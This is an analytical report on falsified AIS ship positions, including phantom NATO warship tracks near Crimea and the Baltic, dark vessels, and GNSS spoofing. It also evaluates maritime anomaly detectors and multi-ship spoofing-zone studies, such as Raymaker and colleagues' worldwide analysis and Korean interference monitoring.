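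Bergman was able to test the results for 15 vessels from seven countries against radar and optical satellite images taken while the ships were supposedly at their broadcast positions. Wherever the pattern indicated a false position, the image showed no ship. He also checked periods when the same vessels were broadcasting normally, and each time the image showed the ship where it was reported to be. This second check rules out the possibility that the satellites were bad at detecting these ships.

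Two of the cases show how solid the evidence can be:

- The American survey ship USNS *Bruce C. Heezen* appeared to sail through the North Sea and into the Baltic between 17 and 23 September 2020. A radar image from 18 September shows two fishing trawlers, 35 and 27 metres long, but not the 100-metre *Heezen*. On 27 September a normal signal placed it near Virginia, which it couldn't have reached from the Baltic in four days.
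- On 17 September 2020 the aircraft carrier HMS *Queen Elizabeth* appeared about 20 miles off Ireland with five British, Dutch and Belgian warships. An optical image shows none of the six, and photographs and news articles placed them in port elsewhere. Britain's Ministry of Defence later confirmed to the BBC that someone had manipulated the tracking data.

The other 80 or so vessels remain suspected cases. For many, no image existed for the right time and place. The destroyer USS *Roosevelt*, for example, appeared four nautical miles inside Russian territorial waters near Kaliningrad on 26 November 2020, but too briefly to check by satellite. Bergman considered a real visit unlikely because it would probably have caused a reaction and made the news. His total could also be too low, because he searched for a single pattern and would have missed false tracks that didn't fit it.

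The best-known case involved the British destroyer HMS *Defender* and the Dutch frigate HNLMS *Evertsen*, which arrived in Odesa, Ukraine, on 18 June 2021. That night, AIS data showed them leaving port and sailing to within two nautical miles of the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. But a live webcam showed both ships still tied up in Odesa, about 180 miles away. The false tracks had the same pattern as those in the Baltic.

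On 23 June the *Defender* did sail past Crimea, entering waters that Russia claims. Russia said it fired warning shots and dropped bombs in the ship's path, which Britain denied. Less than a week later, tracking sites showed the destroyer USS *Ross* about five miles off Crimea, but another webcam showed it in Odesa. The US Navy confirmed that it had been in port, according to TWZ's *U.S. Destroyer Shows Up Right Off Crimea On Vessel Tracking Sites*.

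In these cases the public could check the story within hours because a webcam happened to be pointing at the harbour, but webcams don't cover most of the sea.

### Who made the warship tracks?

Nobody has publicly established who was responsible. Bergman told the BBC that he didn't know, and his report doesn't explain how the false positions got into the data. He first suspected a single shore station, but the reports came from several. Some of those stations were close enough to have received a real signal, but others were too far away. One in Gdynia, Poland, was credited with receiving a position near Kiel, more than 300 miles away. No satellite picked up any of the suspected tracks.

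If the false data existed only in shore networks, nearby crews would not have seen these phantom warships on their own displays. Falsification over the radio is more dangerous because false ships can appear on those displays. *AIS Data Vulnerability Indicated by a Spoofing Case-Study* examined false signals near the Italian island of Elba in December 2019 and found seven real vessels in the affected area.

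Many people suspected Russia. Unnamed British defence sources suggested Russian involvement after the *Defender* case, and Bergman saw "a clear focus" on Russian waters and those around occupied Crimea. His data show 11 warships from NATO countries and their allies apparently entering those waters, but also two Russian warships entering the territorial waters of Ukraine and Poland. The Russian tracks don't rule out Russia, which could have included its own ships as cover, and they don't clearly implicate anyone else. The choice of locations is circumstantial evidence at best.

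The motive is just as uncertain. Anders Puck Nielsen, a naval analyst at the Royal Danish Defence College, told Bateman he suspected it was to warn the two crews that someone was watching them. RUSI's *The UK and Russia as Aggressor and Defender* suggests either mischief or an attempt to build up evidence of hostile intent before the real incident. Bergman thought some of the less dramatic tracks might have been tests, or meant to make people distrust public tracking data. All of these explanations fit what Bergman found, and whoever faked the tracks could have had more than one aim.

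Confusion over terms made the case harder to understand. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *UK Warship victim of Russian Cyberattack* (2021) says the tracks indicated "GPS and AIS spoofing", and an editor's note above a reprint of USNI News' *Positions of Two NATO Ships Were Falsified* (2021) also attributes them to Russian interference with GPS. The BBC reported that GPS was not implicated. The webcam and the message pattern support the BBC's account, since they point to fabricated reports and nothing suggests that the ships' receivers went wrong.

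All these tracks used the names or numbers of real warships. In November 2026 trackers saw a supposed Iranian tanker, the *Khat Shekan*, that probably never existed.

### Cases that are hard to classify

If two ships share an MMSI because someone typed it in wrongly, they can look just like the *Pirop*'s double appearance on a map. Nobody meant to deceive, so this is an error rather than AIS falsification. Images of both positions can often show which has happened. If there is a ship at each, the two are probably sharing a number. If one position is empty, the report from there is false.

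Mismatched identities are so common that they are weak evidence of deception. *Use of "zombie" ships*, from the marine insurers' association IUMI, describes 30 days of AIS data with 573,123 different MMSIs. Only 17% matched a ship in a large commercial database, while 72% appeared to belong to vessels but had no match. Many of those were fishing boats, yachts and other craft that may not need an IMO number. A few are harder to explain, such as the unmatched vessels S&P Global (2025) found that reported lengths above 200 metres. Many of these were on the high seas, where a ship of that size would normally have an IMO number.

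A faulty transponder can also produce a false position without any intent to deceive. Bergman told Bateman that some units consistently shift or flip their coordinates, and that these are easy to spot because the ships appear in the Himalayas or over Antarctica. A fault that moved a ship only a few miles would be much harder to recognise. Other cases have no good explanation. In Bergman's *AIS ship tracking data shows false vessel tracks circling above Point Reyes*, ships thousands of miles away appear to circle a headland near San Francisco. Circles are typical of GNSS spoofing, but a transmitter in California could not have reached those ships.

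Outside interference can benefit the owner of the ship it affects. A Ukrainian spokesman told UNITED24 Media that distorted GPS positions make it impossible to prove that a tanker loaded sanctioned oil at a particular port. One vessel seemed to have loaded "somewhere in a forest". This still counts as GNSS spoofing because the false position came from the receiver. But the owner benefits as if the crew had falsified it, so who benefits from a false position is poor evidence of who caused it.

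A warship that withholds its position is a dark vessel, but it is not falsifying anything. Navies have no obligation to use AIS, and Lord West, a former head of the Royal Navy, told the BBC that warships would never use it in times of tension or war. When warships do broadcast, many give only a generic name such as "Netherlands Warship", which is incomplete but true. A navy that broadcast a false position would be falsifying AIS even if doing so were legal, because the definition depends on truth and intent.

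Warships can lawfully stay silent on AIS, which makes invented tracks more believable. They often broadcast only near ports and in busy waters, and most of the false tracks appeared in those places. A destroyer that appears on AIS for an hour and then vanishes would therefore look fairly normal to an analyst. The *Defender* was broadcasting when it passed Crimea on 23 June 2021, so there was a genuine track to compare with any false one. Global Fishing Watch warned that if the ship had been silent, a false track could have shown it closer to the shore or making threatening manoeuvres.

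## What a detector means by an anomaly in one ship's track

An anomaly is a departure from expected behaviour, so what a detector flags depends on what its designers defined as normal or what was common in its training data. A trawler that doubles back over the same patch of sea is probably fishing, but a tanker doing the same would be odd. *Redefining Maritime Anomaly Detection via Equation-Grounded Synthetic Anomalies* (Hwang, Seo and colleagues, 2026) starts from an established list of five anomalies: leaving the usual route, unexpected AIS activity, an unexpected port arrival, a close approach to another ship, and entry into a restricted area. A zombie ship on an ordinary voyage may show none of these.

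### Unusual, impossible, deceptive or unlawful

An alert may mean any of four things, and each can occur without the other three:

- Unusual: a ship under tow or close to a wind farm can set off software that looks for drifting, although nothing is wrong. At a workshop in December 2018, Irish users discussed how to exclude such ships, according to EMSA's *Automated Behaviour Monitoring WG Workshop 4* (2019).
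- Physically impossible: *SeaSpoofFinder* found ships that seemed to jump back to port. These jumps kept recurring in the data, and spoofing was not the cause.
- Deceptive: a warship could broadcast a false but ordinary-looking track, perhaps without breaking any law.
- Unlawful: Montenegro's delegation told the 2018 workshop about yachts that ignore speed limits in sensitive areas. A speeding yacht's AIS reports can be entirely truthful, and where most yachts speed, it isn't even unusual.

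Software can use a ship's track to calculate how rare a movement is and whether the ship could have made it. It can also check for speeding if someone supplies the speed limit. Deception is harder to detect because it depends on where the ship really was and what the crew intended, which the track doesn't contain.

Raymaker and colleagues look for impossible movement by predicting each ship's next position from its earlier motion and flagging reports that don't fit. They restart the prediction after any gap of more than seven minutes, because its error grows quickly without new data. A track may be flagged because of outside interference, falsification by the crew or a faulty transponder. They try to distinguish these causes only later, by comparing many ships.

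### Learning what is normal

Many detectors learn normal traffic from past data. *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026) describes one for fishing vessels on the open sea. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. The data came from four satellites that collected about 4.05 billion AIS messages worldwide in 2020. The method has five steps:

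1. The researchers cut the data into tracks of 50 messages each, all at least 5 kilometres from a port. Half of the training tracks lasted less than two hours.
2. They turned each message into six numbers: speed, course, heading, and the time, distance and bearing from the previous message. One track is therefore 300 numbers.
3. They trained the network on about a million tracks. One half of it, the encoder, squeezes the 300 numbers into 75, and the other half, the decoder, tries to recover the original 300. There isn't room in 75 numbers for every detail, so the network becomes best at rebuilding common patterns.
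4. To score a new track, they ran it through the network and added up the squared differences between the original numbers and the rebuilt ones. This sum is the reconstruction error.
5. They flagged the track if its error exceeded a threshold, which they set at the average error plus five standard deviations.

A high score means the network rebuilt the track badly, usually because the training data contained few tracks like it. The data had no labels separating genuine tracks from false ones, so tracks with a common kind of false report could get low scores.

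Which tracks count as anomalies depends heavily on the threshold. The network can rebuild a straight passage more easily than the irregular path of a boat drifting with the current, so the researchers sorted tracks into 25 contexts, each a combination of vessel type and reported status, such as a trawler at anchor, and gave each context its own threshold. Using the same network on the same 108,220 test tracks, a single threshold flagged 234 tracks and the separate thresholds flagged 292. Only 156 tracks were on both lists, so more than half of the 370 tracks flagged in total were anomalies under one method but not the other.

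If the errors followed a bell curve, as the researchers assumed, about one track in 3.5 million would exceed the threshold of five standard deviations by chance, so a test of this size would probably have none. Some of the 292 may be real anomalies, but it's also likely that the errors of ordinary tracks don't follow a bell curve.

Context can also expose a false status. In one of the paper's examples, two longliners (boats that fish with long lines of hooks) follow very similar tracks, but one reports that it is fishing and the other that it is under way using its engine. Neither track looks odd, but one of the reports doesn't match the movement. To catch such cases, the researchers gave each context its own decoder, which learned to rebuild only the movements typical of that ship type and status. A mismatch may still be innocent, since a crew can forget to change the status.

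The version with separate decoders flagged 347 tracks, and another with a complete autoencoder for each context flagged 390. The paper describes this as better detection, but the researchers didn't know which ships had misreported anything. They could therefore only count alarms and compare lists, not calculate precision or a false alarm rate.

Other detectors flag far more. The one in *Federated Learning and Trajectory Compression for Enhanced AIS Coverage* (2025) learned from a year of Danish data and then flagged 5,920 of the 168,829 reports from a single day in July 2018. The flagged reports came from 72 of the 94 MMSIs in the data. The detector was meant to help decide which points to keep when compressing tracks, so a false alarm did little harm, but a coast guard could not investigate three quarters of the ships in its waters.

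### Testing a track against expected motion

A different approach starts with a mathematical description of how a ship should move. *Space-based Global Maritime Surveillance. Part II* (2020) contrasts this with the more common method of learning traffic patterns from historical data. *Malicious AIS Spoofing and Abnormal Stealth Deviations* (d'Afflisio, Braca and Willett, 2021) uses the mathematical approach to test whether a ship is broadcasting false positions to hide a change of route.

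One test models a ship's motion as "mean-reverting", meaning that it varies a little but keeps returning to a steady value until the next planned turn. The test compares competing explanations of the data, such as that the ship kept to its route, or that it left the route while its AIS reports still showed it there. For each explanation, the software finds the version that makes the observations most probable, then compares those probabilities. A more complicated explanation can always be adjusted to fit at least as well as a simpler one it includes, so the method also has to allow for complexity.

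The observations include positions from coastal radar and satellites, so the test can catch a false track that looks ordinary. D'Afflisio and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, so their results don't show how well it works with the gaps and mismatches in real traffic data.

### Adding a language model

An analyst can't tell from a score alone why a track was flagged. Park, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *AIS-LLM*, tried to fix this by adding a language model. Their system receives each track as both a series of numbers and a short written description. It forecasts the ship's path, labels the track normal or abnormal, estimates collision risk and writes an explanation.

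The researchers tested anomaly detection on traffic near the Greek port of Piraeus by inserting abnormal positions, headings and speeds into real tracks. The system caught 44% of the anomalies, and about a third of its alarms were false (a precision of 0.66). It still did better overall than the four other models tested. The researchers had already removed all messages with a reported speed above 30 knots, so the test excluded some of the most obviously impossible reports.

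The written explanations need checking. The language model was trained on texts that a program generated from the same AIS numbers, so a fluent explanation adds no independent evidence. One published example describes a ship on a "stable southeastward course" but then gives a heading that changes from 330° to 285°, both in the northwest quarter of the compass. The model was small by current standards, and a stronger one might not make this mistake.

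### Testing on artificial anomalies

Researchers insert anomalies themselves because confirmed deception is scarce and public AIS data rarely include labels for false tracks. *A Novel Evaluation Metric for Unsupervised Learning in AIS-Based Maritime Anomaly Detection* (2026) proposes a way to score detectors without any labels. Such a score can show whether the alarms fit the researchers' idea of an anomaly, but not whether any ship was deceiving anyone.

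Oliva, Tomei and Setola (2026), in *Geometry-Informed Maritime Anomaly Detection Using Probabilistic Roadmaps*, built a detector intended to help protect undersea cables in the Baltic. They took 858 real voyages by general cargo ships between January 2017 and January 2019 and treated all of them as normal. They laid a network of 2,284 points over the sea and linked neighbouring points wherever a straight line between them crossed no land. For each voyage, they measured how far the ship strayed from routes through this network, how much its speed and heading varied, and how long it spent near a cable.

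The researchers also made 858 abnormal voyages by distorting real ones. Some weave from side to side, some take partly random steps, and some are the output of an autoencoder they had deliberately disturbed. In the rest, the ship goes about twice as fast near a cable. The detector was a random forest, a model that combines the answers of many decision trees.

On the 343 voyages held back for testing, the detector's AUC was 0.837. It caught 122 of the 171 artificial anomalies, or 71%, and flagged 38 of the 172 real voyages, a false alarm rate of 22%. Its precision was 76%. However, half of the test voyages were anomalies by design, a far larger share than in real traffic.

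The detector may also have partly learned to recognise traces of the software that made the anomalies, which no real ship would leave. The anomalies near cables aren't very realistic either, since a ship dragging its anchor across a cable would normally slow down. Oliva and colleagues call the experiment a "controlled stress test" and acknowledge that they still need real anomalies to confirm the results. They also didn't test a version without the network of routes, so they can't tell how much the network helped.

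Hwang and colleagues tried to make artificial anomalies less arbitrary by defining each kind with equations. They used tracks of cargo ships and tankers off Western Australia from 2018 to 2020. In a position jump, the ship's reported position shifts sideways but its reported speed and course stay the same. In a route deviation, speed and course change over several reports and the ship gradually leaves its path. For a close approach, they added an imaginary second ship that passes dangerously near. A language model chose where in the track to put each anomaly, and the equations determined what it looked like.

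One study tested 16 detectors with anomalies in 5% of the track segments. It also checked how many of the anomalous reports were among the statistically rarest 5% of all reports.

| Artificial anomaly | Best AUC of any detector | Share found among the rarest 5% of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Position jump | 0.55 | 3% |
| Route deviation | 0.95 | 23% |
| Close approach | 0.75 | 4% |

Rarity was a poor guide to position jumps. A random 5% of the reports would have contained about 5% of the jumps, and the rarest 5% contained slightly fewer. This matters for any detector that equates "rare" with "suspicious".

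For position jumps, even the best detector was barely better than guessing. The jumps in this test were only a few times larger than the normal scatter of the track, so the result suggests that these models are weak against small false shifts in position. It doesn't mean that the detector would miss a much larger jump, such as one that puts a ship on a runway, and a basic speed check would catch a leap of a hundred kilometres.

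The high AUC for route deviations makes detection look better than it is. The researchers also calculated F1, which combines precision with the share of anomalies caught and runs from 0 to 1. Even at the most favourable threshold, F1 for route deviations was 0.39. Close approaches are also difficult, because one ship's track shows only half of the encounter. In a separate experiment with labelled examples, giving a model both ships' tracks raised its F1 from 0.16 to 0.42.

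### What the scores say about a deceiver who adapts

These tests used distortions that were chosen in advance and stayed the same whatever the detector did. Someone who wants to hide a ship can change its behaviour after being caught, or avoid behaviour known to attract attention. The AUC of 0.837 therefore measures how well one detector separated 2017–2019 cargo traffic from four kinds of artificial distortion. The score would probably be lower against a deceiver who adapts, but we can't estimate how much lower from these tests.

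Confirmed cases, such as the *Tivy Gold* and some of the warships in Bergman's search, would be a better test, but Oliva and colleagues, Hwang and colleagues, and Park and colleagues did not test their detectors on such cases. Even confirmed cases would probably make a detector look too good, because they include only the deceptions that somebody uncovered.

### Alert systems in use

EMSA's alert service is simpler than most of the detectors in these studies. EMSA's *Automated Behaviour Monitoring* describes a set of algorithms, in use since 2015, that search position reports for behaviours such as drifting, meeting another ship at sea, changing speed suddenly and failing to report. Users choose which ships and areas to monitor, and the fastest algorithms send an alert within about 15 minutes. An EMSA leaflet of the same name calls this a "rule-based system". An advantage of rules is that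 the person who receives an alert can tell what triggered it.

By October 2018, 15 EU states and four EU bodies were using the service, and more than 300 alert set-ups were active. Customs officers used it to follow particular ships, and the EU's naval force used it against piracy off Somalia. The simplest alert, for a ship entering or leaving a chosen area, was among the most popular. *Monitoring of Underwater Critical Infrastructures* (2023) found that researchers had given this kind of anomaly little attention and concentrated on departures from usual routes. Published test scores are therefore of little use for judging some of the alerts that officials relied on most.

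The minutes of EMSA's *Automated Behaviour Monitoring Workshop 3* (2017) record that users wanted a better database of ships to prevent false alarms. Over three years later, France was still complaining about outdated ship identifiers, according to EMSA's *Automated Behaviour Monitoring and Advanced Analytics* (2021). France, Denmark and the EU's fisheries agency also wanted summary reports, because the service could send an alert for every position. Ireland wanted to leave fishing vessels out of the analysis of drifting. The service can also miss things, because Class B equipment may not send all the data that some alerts need, as Frontex, the EU's border agency, warned in 2017.

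False positions also cause problems for rules that assume a ship is where it reports to be. EMSA (2024) reports that at a workshop that November, users discussed how satellite navigation jamming affects alerts, but it gives no figures. EMSA had been considering machine learning since at least 2018. In a May 2026 interview with Naftika Chronika, the agency was still "looking into" new ways to use the technology to sort and connect incoming data.

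Nordic Warden is a British-led operation by the Joint Expeditionary Force, a group of ten northern European countries, to protect undersea cables and pipelines. The operation uses AI to combine AIS with other data and calculate the risk from each vessel entering an area of interest, according to the UK government's *Joint Expeditionary Force activates UK-led reaction system to track threats*. In June 2024 the force sent ships and aircraft to monitor vessels whose past or present behaviour "warrants investigation", according to its *NORDIC WARDEN enhances protection of critical undersea infrastructure* (2024). The countries activated Nordic Warden again around the start of 2025, after damage to the Estlink 2 cable in the Baltic.

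Risk in this sense is broader than anomaly. Navy Times' *British-led force to use AI in tracking Russia's shadow fleet* (2025) reports that the force was watching 22 areas and would warn its members and NATO allies if its system found a potential risk. Officials had already registered ships of Russia's shadow fleet in the system so that they could watch them closely near important sites. A listed tanker may therefore get extra attention while sailing a normal course. The aim was to guard against both sabotage and extreme negligence, so a useful warning doesn't have to establish what the crew intended.

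Neither EMSA nor the Joint Expeditionary Force appears to have published a false alarm rate or precision for its alerts. EMSA's minutes record praise for the service, including that it was a "game changer" for the EU's naval force, as well as the complaints about false and excessive alerts. They don't record how many alerts users checked or how many of those were wrong.

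## Detecting interference from many ships at once

A ship that appears to jump 50 kilometres may have a faulty receiver, share its MMSI with another ship, be broadcasting a false position on purpose, or be affected by interference from someone else's transmitter. Its track alone rarely shows which. If a dozen unrelated ships nearby make the same jump within a few minutes, outside interference is by far the most likely explanation, because otherwise a dozen receivers would have to fail, or a dozen crews falsify their positions, in the same way at the same time.

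The California outage of 29 January 2026 is a rare case in which officials traced simultaneous reports to a likely source, a GPS test. Of the seven ships involved, six were in touch with local traffic controllers and the seventh was 40 miles away, according to minutes of the LA/LB Harbor Safety Committee (2026), which covers the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Some ships lost GPS completely, others lost only one of their two units, and no ship at anchor noticed a problem. A method that required every ship in an area to show interference would have missed the outage.

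Agreement among ships is also weaker evidence of interference if the ships are connected. For example, the positions of a dozen sanctioned tankers in the Black Sea froze in the same minute, probably because someone was falsifying them together.

### From odd reports to episodes

Raymaker and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology used this reasoning to search for GNSS spoofing worldwide. They analysed AIS data on more than 367,000 vessels from late November 2024 to early February 2025. Their software first examines each ship separately.

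The predictions described earlier come from a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects. It assumes that a ship keeps its speed and course, and it corrects its estimate with each new report. Large ships turn and change speed slowly, so the predictions are good enough for the few minutes between reports. A report counts as anomalous if it fails any of three checks:

- Position: the ship reports being more than 5 kilometres from where the filter predicted.
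- Speed: the ship would have to be moving faster than 60 knots. Common container ships have design speeds of about 19 to 25 knots, and fast patrol boats sprint at 35 to 45.
- Land: the position is on land, with a margin of a kilometre so that ships close to the coast don't fail.

The 5-kilometre limit is loose because reflected signals and timing errors can shift a genuine position by hundreds of metres. Even so, 36% of vessels had at least one report that exceeded it, so a single bad report is very weak evidence of interference. An episode therefore begins only when at least 70% of the reports in a 30-minute window are anomalous. It ends after two hours without an anomaly.

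The researchers found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 ships, fewer than 1% of the vessels. The episodes added up to 31,328 hours, but 71% lasted less than an hour, and just over half of the affected ships had only one. Only 3% of episodes involved positions on land, such as the ships on runways that make the news. Most episodes came from reports that were too far from the prediction or implied an impossible speed.

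### From episodes to zones

The next stage compares ships. For each episode, the software draws a line from the ship's last plausible position before it to its first plausible position after it. Places where lines from several ships cross are possible sites of a shared disturbance.

The software then groups nearby crossings. It uses a radius of 50 kilometres, roughly the reach of a transmitter on the ground, and requires at least five crossings. It drops any ship whose episodes never overlap with another ship's in place and time. After merging groups that recurred, the researchers had 31 persistent zones.

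They also checked that the ships in each zone were unrelated. The median zone contained ships from 30 flag states and of five types, and a median of 72% of the ships in a zone followed the same pattern of displacement. That many separate operators are unlikely to have coordinated this. One zone consisted mostly of ships with a single flag, which is unsurprising because it was in inland China.

Comparing ships can also show that a problem is limited to one of them. The tanker *Hyperion*, which carried Russian oil and was later sanctioned, appeared at false inland positions near Vladivostok while other ships on the same route showed nothing similar. The cause was therefore probably on board, and Raymaker and colleagues concluded that the ship was falsifying its position. Faulty equipment could also affect a single ship, but it would be less likely to malfunction only when the ship was approaching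 port.

### How strong is the evidence for each zone?

The researchers graded the zones by how distinctive the pattern was and whether anyone else had reported spoofing there.

| Grade | Zones | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pattern and outside reports | 13 | Black Sea, Red Sea, off Gaza, Strait of Hormuz, East Asia |
| Clear pattern, no outside reports | 9 | Baltic and North Sea, Gulf of Mexico, Panama Canal, Canary Islands, Caspian Sea |
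| Weaker pattern, no outside reports | 9 | Rivers in China and Russia, Celtic Sea, Adriatic |

They count the 22 zones in the top two rows as showing strong evidence of GNSS spoofing, but the evidence varies a lot within each row.

The Red Sea zone is among the most convincing examples. On 21 January 2025 the bulk carrier *Charmous* appeared to jump onto a straight line running out from Port Sudan, and at least 11 other ships nearby showed the same displacement at overlapping times. The latitude of these false tracks matched, to the fifth decimal place (about a metre), the one that the *MSC Antonia* reported before it ran aground that May. Such an exact match is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the same source probably caused the interference both times.

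A separate dataset supports the finding of an interference zone off Gaza. Ships there appeared to jump to Queen Alia International Airport in Jordan, in bursts that coincided with heavy fighting. *SeaSpoofFinder*, a public tool that uses a different AIS feed, found that ships in Haifa harbour appeared to be near the same airport a year later.

For some of the other zones, "documented" means only that someone had reported spoofing in the same part of the world. The six East Asian zones count as documented because of circular tracks and earlier reports from Shanghai and elsewhere in China. But one of the six is in the Gulf of Thailand, and the paper classifies three as mainly straight-line displacements.

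The study treats a zone in the Baltic as newly identified, but its centre is close to the Russian enclave of Kaliningrad, where others had already measured interference. According to GPSPATRON's *New GNSS Interference Report Released*, a sensor at Gdynia Maritime University in Poland had recorded persistent jamming over six months. GPSPATRON, which makes such sensors, and the university then put one on a research ship. Their report, *GNSS Interference Monitoring in the Baltic Sea* (2025), covers June to October of that year. Unlike AIS, these sensors measure the satellite signals directly. But the ship took its measurements months after the Georgia Tech data, so they support the general location rather than any particular episode.

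### Checking the method without knowing the truth

Raymaker and colleagues could not calculate a false alarm rate because nobody knows which of the world's ships really received counterfeit signals. AIS data don't include the signals a receiver used, and no independent record shows where all those ships actually were. The paper's peer reviewers raised the missing error rates as a concern, and the researchers agreed that they could not measure these rates.

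The researchers relied on indirect checks. In one, they ran the software on traffic in 22 of the world's busiest ports, none of which had reported spoofing. It flagged a median of less than 0.1% of ships per port, and no more than 1% in any port. Hamburg had the highest share, with 11 ships out of 1,373, which the researchers traced to MMSIs shared by several ships. Crowded water and signals bouncing off port structures therefore don't seem to cause many false alarms.

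The 22 ports are an imperfect comparison because one of them, Hong Kong, is near one of the study's own spoofing zones. The software flagged 5 of 5,900 ships there, and if the zone is real, some of those flags may have been correct. The check also can't measure how much spoofing the software missed.

The researchers also checked whether the zones depended on the settings they chose. All 31 zones remained when they moved the 5-kilometre limit anywhere between 2 and 10 kilometres, but only 17 remained when the persistence rule required 90% of the reports in a window to be anomalous. Under most settings, the zones that disappeared had 12 ships or fewer. This is good evidence that the larger zones don't depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers, but it doesn't show what caused them, because a data fault that affected many ships could also produce zones that survive these changes.

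### Data faults that imitate interference

Researchers in South Korea focused more on removing such faults. In *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring*, they searched about 966 million AIS messages from 37,460 ships in Korean waters in November and December 2024.

The researchers first removed nearly a million reports, from only 144 MMSIs, in which ships with the same MMSI were broadcasting from different places. They kept the reports if the same kind of overlap appeared on several MMSIs in one area, because a shared disturbance could have caused it. Repeats of old messages were far more widespread, and the researchers removed about 2.4 million of them, from a third of all the ships. In one example, a moving ship's position, speed and course reappeared unchanged 57 seconds later, so the ship would have seemed to move backwards on a map.

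The remaining data still contained about a million reports of implausible movement. Only 76 ships produced 86% of them. One ship appeared in the same wrong patch of sea on each of the 47 days it sent reports, while nearby ships showed nothing unusual, which suggests a fault on board.

The Korean researchers also looked for the gaps in reporting that jamming causes, which the Georgia Tech method ignores. They flagged any gap that lasted at least a minute and was more than three times the ship's usual interval between reports. 65% of ships had at least one flagged gap, mostly because of routine breaks in reporting.

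The software then grouped anomalies less than 10 kilometres and 30 minutes apart. A group counted as an event only if it included more than one ship and at least 60% of its ships were affected. For gaps, the researchers also checked that messages were still arriving from elsewhere, since a failure in the receiving network would make every ship appear silent. This left 48 events that looked like spoofing and 98 that looked like jamming. Of the roughly one million reports of implausible movement, only 424 were part of a spoofing-like event.

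One of the jamming-like events is fairly persuasive. On 26 December, AIS messages from five ships southwest of the island of Jeju stopped together for 16 minutes and then resumed together. The network was clearly working, because messages kept arriving from 356 other ships within about 150 kilometres. Five crews are also unlikely to have switched AIS off and on again at the same times.

The researchers' example of spoofing is weaker. On 2 December, three ships were within about 2 kilometres of each other, and the reported positions of two of them repeatedly jumped, by up to 211 metres between reports a second apart. Raymaker and colleagues attribute errors of a few hundred metres to reflections and other ordinary causes. The jumps shared a direction and size, which suggests a common cause, but two ships are a small sample. Most of the other events probably involved few ships too, since the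 48 spoofing-like events involved only 134 ships in all.

South Korea's military announced in early November 2024 that jamming had affected ships and aircraft in the region, so some interference was certainly present. The announcement didn't give enough detail to match it to individual events. Checking detections against confirmed interference is a problem for the whole field. The Korean researchers report that none of the 44 studies of AIS anomalies in a 2022 review by Wolsing and colleagues had tested its method against confirmed cases of satellite navigation interference.

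*SeaSpoofFinder* uses a simpler rule. The reported positions of at least two ships must jump from the same area, typically within 10 kilometres of each other, to the same place, typically within 10 metres. This tight limit partly makes up for requiring only two ships. Between mid-December 2025 and mid-February 2026, the tool repeatedly flagged the waters around Kaliningrad, St Petersburg, Novorossiysk, Sevastopol, Murmansk and Haifa. It also detected a brief episode in Moscow, probably from the reported positions of boats on the river.

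Its developers used the shape of the circles and the number of ships on each to help tell false circles from real ones. Near Kaliningrad and Novorossiysk, the circles were smooth, several ships appeared on the same one, and ships jumped from one circle to another. Off Haifa, many circles were lopsided and had only one ship each, so they were probably made by boats fishing or manoeuvring.

The tool still mistakes some data faults for interference. Every day it flags a similar cluster of events around Amsterdam, in which some ships briefly appear as far away as Africa. The developers think the jumps back to port described earlier cause part of this. In a busy harbour, several ships that left from the same place can show the fault at once, so they satisfy the two-ship rule without any interference. Agreement among ships is therefore good evidence only if a fault in the data system could not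 have caused it.

The Georgia Tech study's zone in the Gulf of Mexico is the hardest case to judge. On 31 December 2024, almost 200 vessels there appeared to jump at the same time, along north–south and east–west lines thousands of kilometres long. Raymaker and colleagues take the uniform directions as a sign of spoofing. But SeaSpoofFinder automatically discards such jumps, because an error in one coordinate of a message would also make a ship appear to jump due north, south, east or west.

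There is some evidence for both spoofing and corrupted coordinates. The jumps also appear in public American data, so a fault in the commercial feed alone is unlikely, and random errors would not all happen at once. But the centre of the zone is on the Texas coast near Galveston, and if many ships around a busy port each had one corrupted coordinate, their jumps would form the same kind of cross. Counterfeit signals would more typically give all the ships a similar false position, which is the pattern SeaSpoofFinder was built to find. Raymaker and colleagues rule out many other causes, including reflections, reused MMSIs and a magnetic storm later that day, but corrupted coordinates are not among them. The evidence for spoofing in this zone is therefore weaker than its grade suggests.

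### What the methods leave out

Raymaker and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on spoofing worldwide. Their method leaves out displacements of less than 5 kilometres, episodes shorter than 30 minutes, periods when fewer than 70% of reports are anomalous, and anything that affects only one ship. The California event would probably not have counted, since Haley and Goward report that the most dramatic jumps lasted only a few minutes.

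The strict rules greatly reduce the number of ships counted. In the Gulf of Mexico zone, 13 vessels met them at the monthly peak, but 1,196 had at least one anomalous report. The true number affected could be anywhere in between, or close to zero if a data fault caused the reports. The total is a lower bound only if interference really occurred in the zones it includes.

All three methods set aside cases involving a single ship. The Korean researchers accept that they may discard a real spoofing case as a duplicate MMSI if no other ship nearby shows the same pattern. Their method is less sensitive where traffic is light, because there may be no second ship to compare. AIS coverage is uneven, so Raymaker and colleagues don't take a lack of detections in an area as evidence that it is free of interference.

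## Finding ships that do not broadcast

Comparing AIS tracks can reveal interference, but finding a ship that sends no reports takes a sensor such as satellite radar. Radar detections that match no AIS track, called unmatched detections, are often not dark vessels, and dark vessels are often doing nothing illegal.

| Ship | Dark vessel? | Unmatched on radar? | Illicit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fishing boat exempt from AIS | Yes | Yes, if radar can detect it | Not for being silent |
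| Cargo ship transmitting where reception is poor | No | Yes | No |
| Ship whose receiver is being spoofed | No | Yes | No |
| Tanker silent under naval escort | Yes | Yes | Not for being silent |
| Zombie ship broadcasting its true position | No | No | Yes |

*Dark VesselNet* (Arun Sharma, 2026), which describes a design for a detection system, makes a similar distinction. Software can find an unmatched object or a gap in a ship's reports, but it can't determine the ship's legal status from either. Sharma has tested only the software's components, so the paper has no detection results.

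### Exempt boats and poor reception

Many fishing boats and pleasure craft are too small for the international AIS rules, though national rules can be stricter. *Habitat selection differs between social and solitary foraging in a wide-ranging seabird*, a study that used AIS to locate trawlers, reports that Britain and the EU require AIS on fishing vessels longer than 15 metres. It also cites a comparison in which AIS captured only a quarter of the fishing time recorded by the vessel monitoring system, a separate tracker that reports to fisheries authorities. A boat missing from public data may therefore still be visible to its own government.

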